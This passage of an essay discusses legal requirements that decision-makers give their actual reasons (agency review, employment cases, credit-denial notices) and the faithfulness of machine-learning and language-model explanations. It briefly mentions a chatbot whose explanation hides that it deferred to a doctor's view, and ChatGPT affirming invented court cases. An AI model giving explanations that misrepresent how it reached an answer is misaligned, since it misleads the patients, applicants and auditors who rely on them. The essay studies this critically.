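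The Supreme Court found that courts had not done this. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, arguing that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own experience justified a strict rule. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the Commission might have been entitled to act on this ground. But the Commission had not done so, and the Court held that its action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

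The opinion justifies this rule in two ways. First, Congress had asked the Commission, not the courts, to judge what was fair to investors, and judges who upheld the order on a policy the Commission had never adopted would be making that judgement themselves. Second, courts cannot review a decision unless they know what it was based on.

The Court contrasted this with appeals from lower courts, where it upholds a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. An appeals court can state the right legal ground itself, so sending the case back would be wasteful. But it cannot supply a finding of fact that only a jury could make.

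Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was only making it "use more words". His complaint has some force, because the Commission recast its reasons and reached the same result, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the order stand when the case returned in 1947.

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court compares an agency's defence with the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The court doesn't check whether those grounds led the officials to their decision. If the commissioners had acted out of dislike for the managers and written a sound opinion to hide it, a court could still have upheld their order. The rule therefore excludes reasons that an agency thinks of after the decision, but not reasons that it gave at the time and that had no influence on the decision.

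### A contrived reason for a census question

The Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) summarises the ruling as finding this rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. The majority, then, thought Ross had given a sound reason that had not led to his decision.

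The Court inferred this from the order of events. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross took steps towards adding the question a week into his tenure, without any concern for voting rights. His staff tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the evidence "tells a story that does not match" Ross's explanation (quoted in Courthouse News). Queloz would recognise this kind of evidence because it consists of what a person said and did before the act.

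*Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, an article from the broadcaster NWPB, quotes the Court's majority as saying that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Otherwise, the majority said, judicial review would be "an empty ritual". A court learns nothing about how an agency decided by examining a reason that played no part in the decision. Opponents also gain little by refuting that reason, because the agency never relied on it.

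Four of the nine justices opposed sending the decision back to the department. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports that he expected opponents of later government decisions to make full use of the new approach. This is a real problem, because many officials contribute to a large decision and their motives seldom agree. Justice Breyer, who agreed that the decision was unlawful, thought the rationale itself was unsound, since the evidence indicated that the question would produce less accurate citizenship data.

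### Reasons an employer finds later

The Nashville Banner dismissed Christine McKennon at sixty-two, after she had worked there for thirty years. *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Company* (1996), a law review note, recounts that the company said it was reducing its workforce, while she said it had dismissed her because of her age. The company later found evidence of misconduct that would have led it to dismiss her anyway. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), the Supreme Court had to decide whether this discovery barred her from all relief.

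The justices unanimously held that it did not. Spitz Law Firm's *After Acquired Evidence* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". Her misconduct may have justified dismissal, but it could not have been the company's reason for dismissing her on any view of reasons, causal or non-causal. The Court also wanted such cases to continue because they can expose patterns of discrimination. If an employer could end a lawsuit by searching for a better reason, people might never learn the original one.

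According to Coffield Law's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner*, the later discovery could still limit an employee's right to return to the job or to recover all her lost wages. So the Court used the company's actual motive to decide whether it could be liable, and the justification the company found later to help decide the remedy.

Twenty years later, the Fifth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, considered a case in which two employers presented later reasons as the original ones. Manpower and Freescale gave four reasons for dismissing a worker named Burton, and the court noted that at least two of them arose after the decision to dismiss her. It overturned a judgment in the companies' favour. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *A Smorgasbord of Termination Reasons That Might Be Used Against You* that the employer's reasoning "at the moment" of the decision is what matters. A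 reason must therefore have been able to influence the decision when it was made, but an employer can still state that reason truthfully a month later. Similarly, a model's explanation can be true even though it comes after the answer.

### When any good reason will do

Courts ignore the legislature's actual motive when they apply *rational-basis review*, a lenient constitutional test for laws that treat groups differently. Challengers must rule out every conceivable reason for the distinction. *FCC v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993) concerned a law under which a cable television system could be exempt from regulation if it served buildings under common ownership, but not if it linked separately owned buildings. In a passage quoted in *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), the Supreme Court called it "entirely irrelevant" whether a conceivable reason had actually motivated the legislature.

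The Court explained that it never requires legislatures to state their reasons. The test also protects elected lawmakers from judges who might overturn laws out of dislike. A separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Railroad Retirement Board v. Fritz* adds that too much attention to motives could make a law valid in one state while an identically worded law was invalid in a neighbouring state. Motive still matters under this opinion. A court could accept a purpose that could have moved an impartial legislature, but it would doubt the legislature's impartiality if harming a disfavoured group appeared to be its aim.

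Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and lower courts' judgments on grounds that those courts never gave, but does not do the same for agency decisions. These rules are consistent given what each reviewer has to decide. An appeals court doesn't depend on the lower court's reasoning because it can work out the law for itself. But it can't exercise an agency's discretion, so it has to know that the agency did. In *Beach*, the question was whether a legislature could reasonably have passed the law, so any good reason was enough to uphold it. In McKennon's case, the law prohibited the motive itself.

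A journal editor who can't assess a paper's statistics herself is in the same position as a court reviewing an agency. She relies on the referee's expert judgement, so she needs to know that he exercised it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have a similar duty to give the actual basis of a decision, even when a machine-learning model makes it. If a lender refuses someone credit, it must send a notice with the "principal reasons". The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the act. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) set out the requirements in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may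 list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. So a lender can't cite an applicant's short time in her job if its model didn't consider this, even if it would have been a good reason to refuse her.

Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less likely to discriminate, and it wanted applicants to be able to correct errors or improve their chances next time. A reason that played no part in the refusal would serve neither aim, because it could hide discrimination and lead an applicant to fix something that had not mattered.

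The rule still applies to machine-learning models, although some of the guidance that said so is gone. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms had to give accurate reasons in full. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. In 2026 it also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend it to be. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, none of this changed the act's requirements or the official interpretation on which the accuracy rule depends.

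Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations of machine decisions can do what the law expects of reasons. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, allowing people to challenge them, respecting human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that giving reasons improves decisions because a person takes more care when she knows she must justify herself, a pressure that does not apply to a model. In their view, machine explanations are well suited only to strengthening authority, so they may persuade people to accept decisions that do not deserve it.

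This is a good argument against explanations that nobody checks, but it is less convincing for credit notices, because a lender chooses its model and can respond to pressure even if the model can't. An accurate notice can also help an applicant find a mistake in her records, whether a person or a program made the decision.

### What "faithful" leaves open

A lender that wants to give its model's real reasons still has to decide what would make its notice accurate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". People agree that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour, but listing factors does not by itself amount to a definite claim about it.

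Two common measures show the problem. Let *s* be the score that a model gives to an application, with a high score counting towards refusal. Let *x* be the full application and *R* the factors that the explanation lists. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score is lost when only the listed factors remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when those factors are taken away:

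$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose an applicant has a low income and has missed payments. Either problem alone, or both together, would give her a score of 0.9, and with neither she would score 0.1. An explanation that lists only her income has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is perfect. But removing her income leaves the missed payments, so its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which suggests that her income made no difference. The explanation is accurate if it claims that her income was enough for a refusal, but not if it claims that the refusal depended on her income.

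Shanklin and colleagues describe eight such measures with one formula:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega; s)].$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *ν* determines which altered applications to compare with the original, *ℓ* defines what result would support the explanation in each comparison, and *𝒜* combines the results into one score. They think the purpose of an explanation should guide these choices.

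They illustrate this with a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. The method starts with an approved applicant's profile and replaces its values, one factor at a time, with the refused applicant's. It then averages each factor's effect over every possible order of replacement. In the example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the model's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Whichever factor is replaced second adds all 4 points, so each averages 2.

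| Factor | Points under the bank's method | Fall in the score if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and credit inquiries, but improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If a bank had misreported how much credit she was using, the notice would give her no reason to check.

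Listing the factors that would help most if corrected is not a complete solution either. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat factors that interact. They are more definite that the profile used for comparison should be close to the standard for approval, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' own illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure.

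All four factors raised this applicant's score, so with either way of choosing, her notice would list only factors that affected it. The purpose of an explanation helps to select among the reasons for a decision, but it can't make a factor that the model never used one of those reasons.

The argument is harder to extend to tests of language models' explanations. Shanklin and colleagues consider only lists and weightings of input factors, and measures that compare a model's scores on different inputs. They acknowledge that researchers might also disagree about which facts make any explanation accurate. A corruption test and a prediction test may reflect this kind of disagreement, because someone who wants the stated reason to have produced the answer defines accuracy differently from someone who only wants it to fit the model's other answers.

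### The story a reader takes from an explanation

In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed another way to complete the definition. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and suggested that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. Faithfulness then depends on both which factors an explanation mentions and how a reader will think they led to the result.

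Under the 2021 proposal, the chatbot that agreed with a doctor's suspicion of gout gave the patient an unfaithful explanation if it deferred to the doctor, because she assumes it reached its diagnosis from her symptoms alone. Similarly, someone refused credit because of missed payments may assume she would have been approved without them. If her income would still have led to a refusal, the notice has misled her.

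Readers make different assumptions about how a decision was made. A doctor might assume that the chatbot took her colleague's opinion into account, while the patient assumes that it did not. One explanation can't match both assumptions. Readers may also infer far more from fluent prose than any short explanation could support. A developer can change the explanation to fit what readers assume or tell them how to read it.

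### Checking, contesting and looking for bias

Someone checking an answer may not need to know how the model reached it. Sarkar gives the example of a program that writes spreadsheet formulas from ordinary English. Its user needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and details of the model's workings might only confuse him. A sound argument that played no part in producing the formula would help him as much as one that did, provided he can follow and test it. He is like the appeals court that can state the correct law for itself.

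Someone contesting a decision needs to know the reason that actually produced it. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her for missed payments, but its model relied on her use of credit, she could prove that she had never missed a payment and still be refused. She also needs to know whether removing the actual reason would change the result, which an accurate list of factors may not show. The official interpretation of Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

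An investigator looking for bias needs more than the reason for one decision. Suppose a model marks applicants down for their postcode, and the postcode stands in for race. A notice that lists the postcode is accurate, because the postcode did affect the decision, but nobody could tell from that notice alone that the model was treating racial groups differently. The investigator would have to compare many applicants, change details such as the postcode, and find out why the model gives it weight. Herbert, the personnel manager whom Baum and colleagues describe, needs this information to tell whether he is taking part in discrimination.

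The three may disagree about the same explanation without any being mistaken. For example, the spreadsheet user can reasonably ignore a background cause that the investigator most wants to find.

### Judging explanations by their use

Sarkar thinks language models' explanations are useful for checking and thinking, but not for learning how a model reached its output. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should reply that it cannot explain its own behaviour but can offer arguments for and against its answer. He cites evidence that readers understood more when questions prompted them to reflect, and that explanations phrased as questions helped people judge whether reasoning was logical.

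He warns that users may otherwise become overconfident and stop thinking critically. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The example shows the danger of using a model to check itself, but it is not quite a failure of self-explanation, because the lawyers asked whether the cases existed, not why ChatGPT had cited them. They could have checked this in a legal database.

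Sarkar's proposed disclaimer also goes too far in saying a model is incapable of explaining its behaviour. Models' explanations improve predictions of their answers, though nobody has shown that a particular explanation draws on what produced the answer. A more accurate disclaimer would say the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Arguments for and against a decision are also of limited help to someone refused credit, who has to deal with the lender's actual basis for refusing.

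Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by their *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to a doctor. Several models could argue for different views so that a group considers more possibilities. Models could also put technical explanations of other programs into plain language, with a further check that they had not added or left out causes.

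They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also advise treating self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a doctor who checks the evidence for a diagnosis can safely act on a good argument even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis. But faithfulness is essential for an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected an applicant.

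Usefulness is also a risky standard because a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Explanations can also help on average without being accurate, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights. Usefulness also depends on whose purposes an explanation serves, since a lender would benefit from a notice that persuaded every refused applicant not to complain.

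Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring whether explanations improve people's accuracy, confidence and decisions compared with having no explanation, though they offer no experiments of their own. Such experiments would need to include wrong answers with persuasive arguments, because an explanation that makes people trust a model more will look helpful whenever the model is right. For credit notices, a better measure would be how often applicants with an error in their records find it and get the decision changed.
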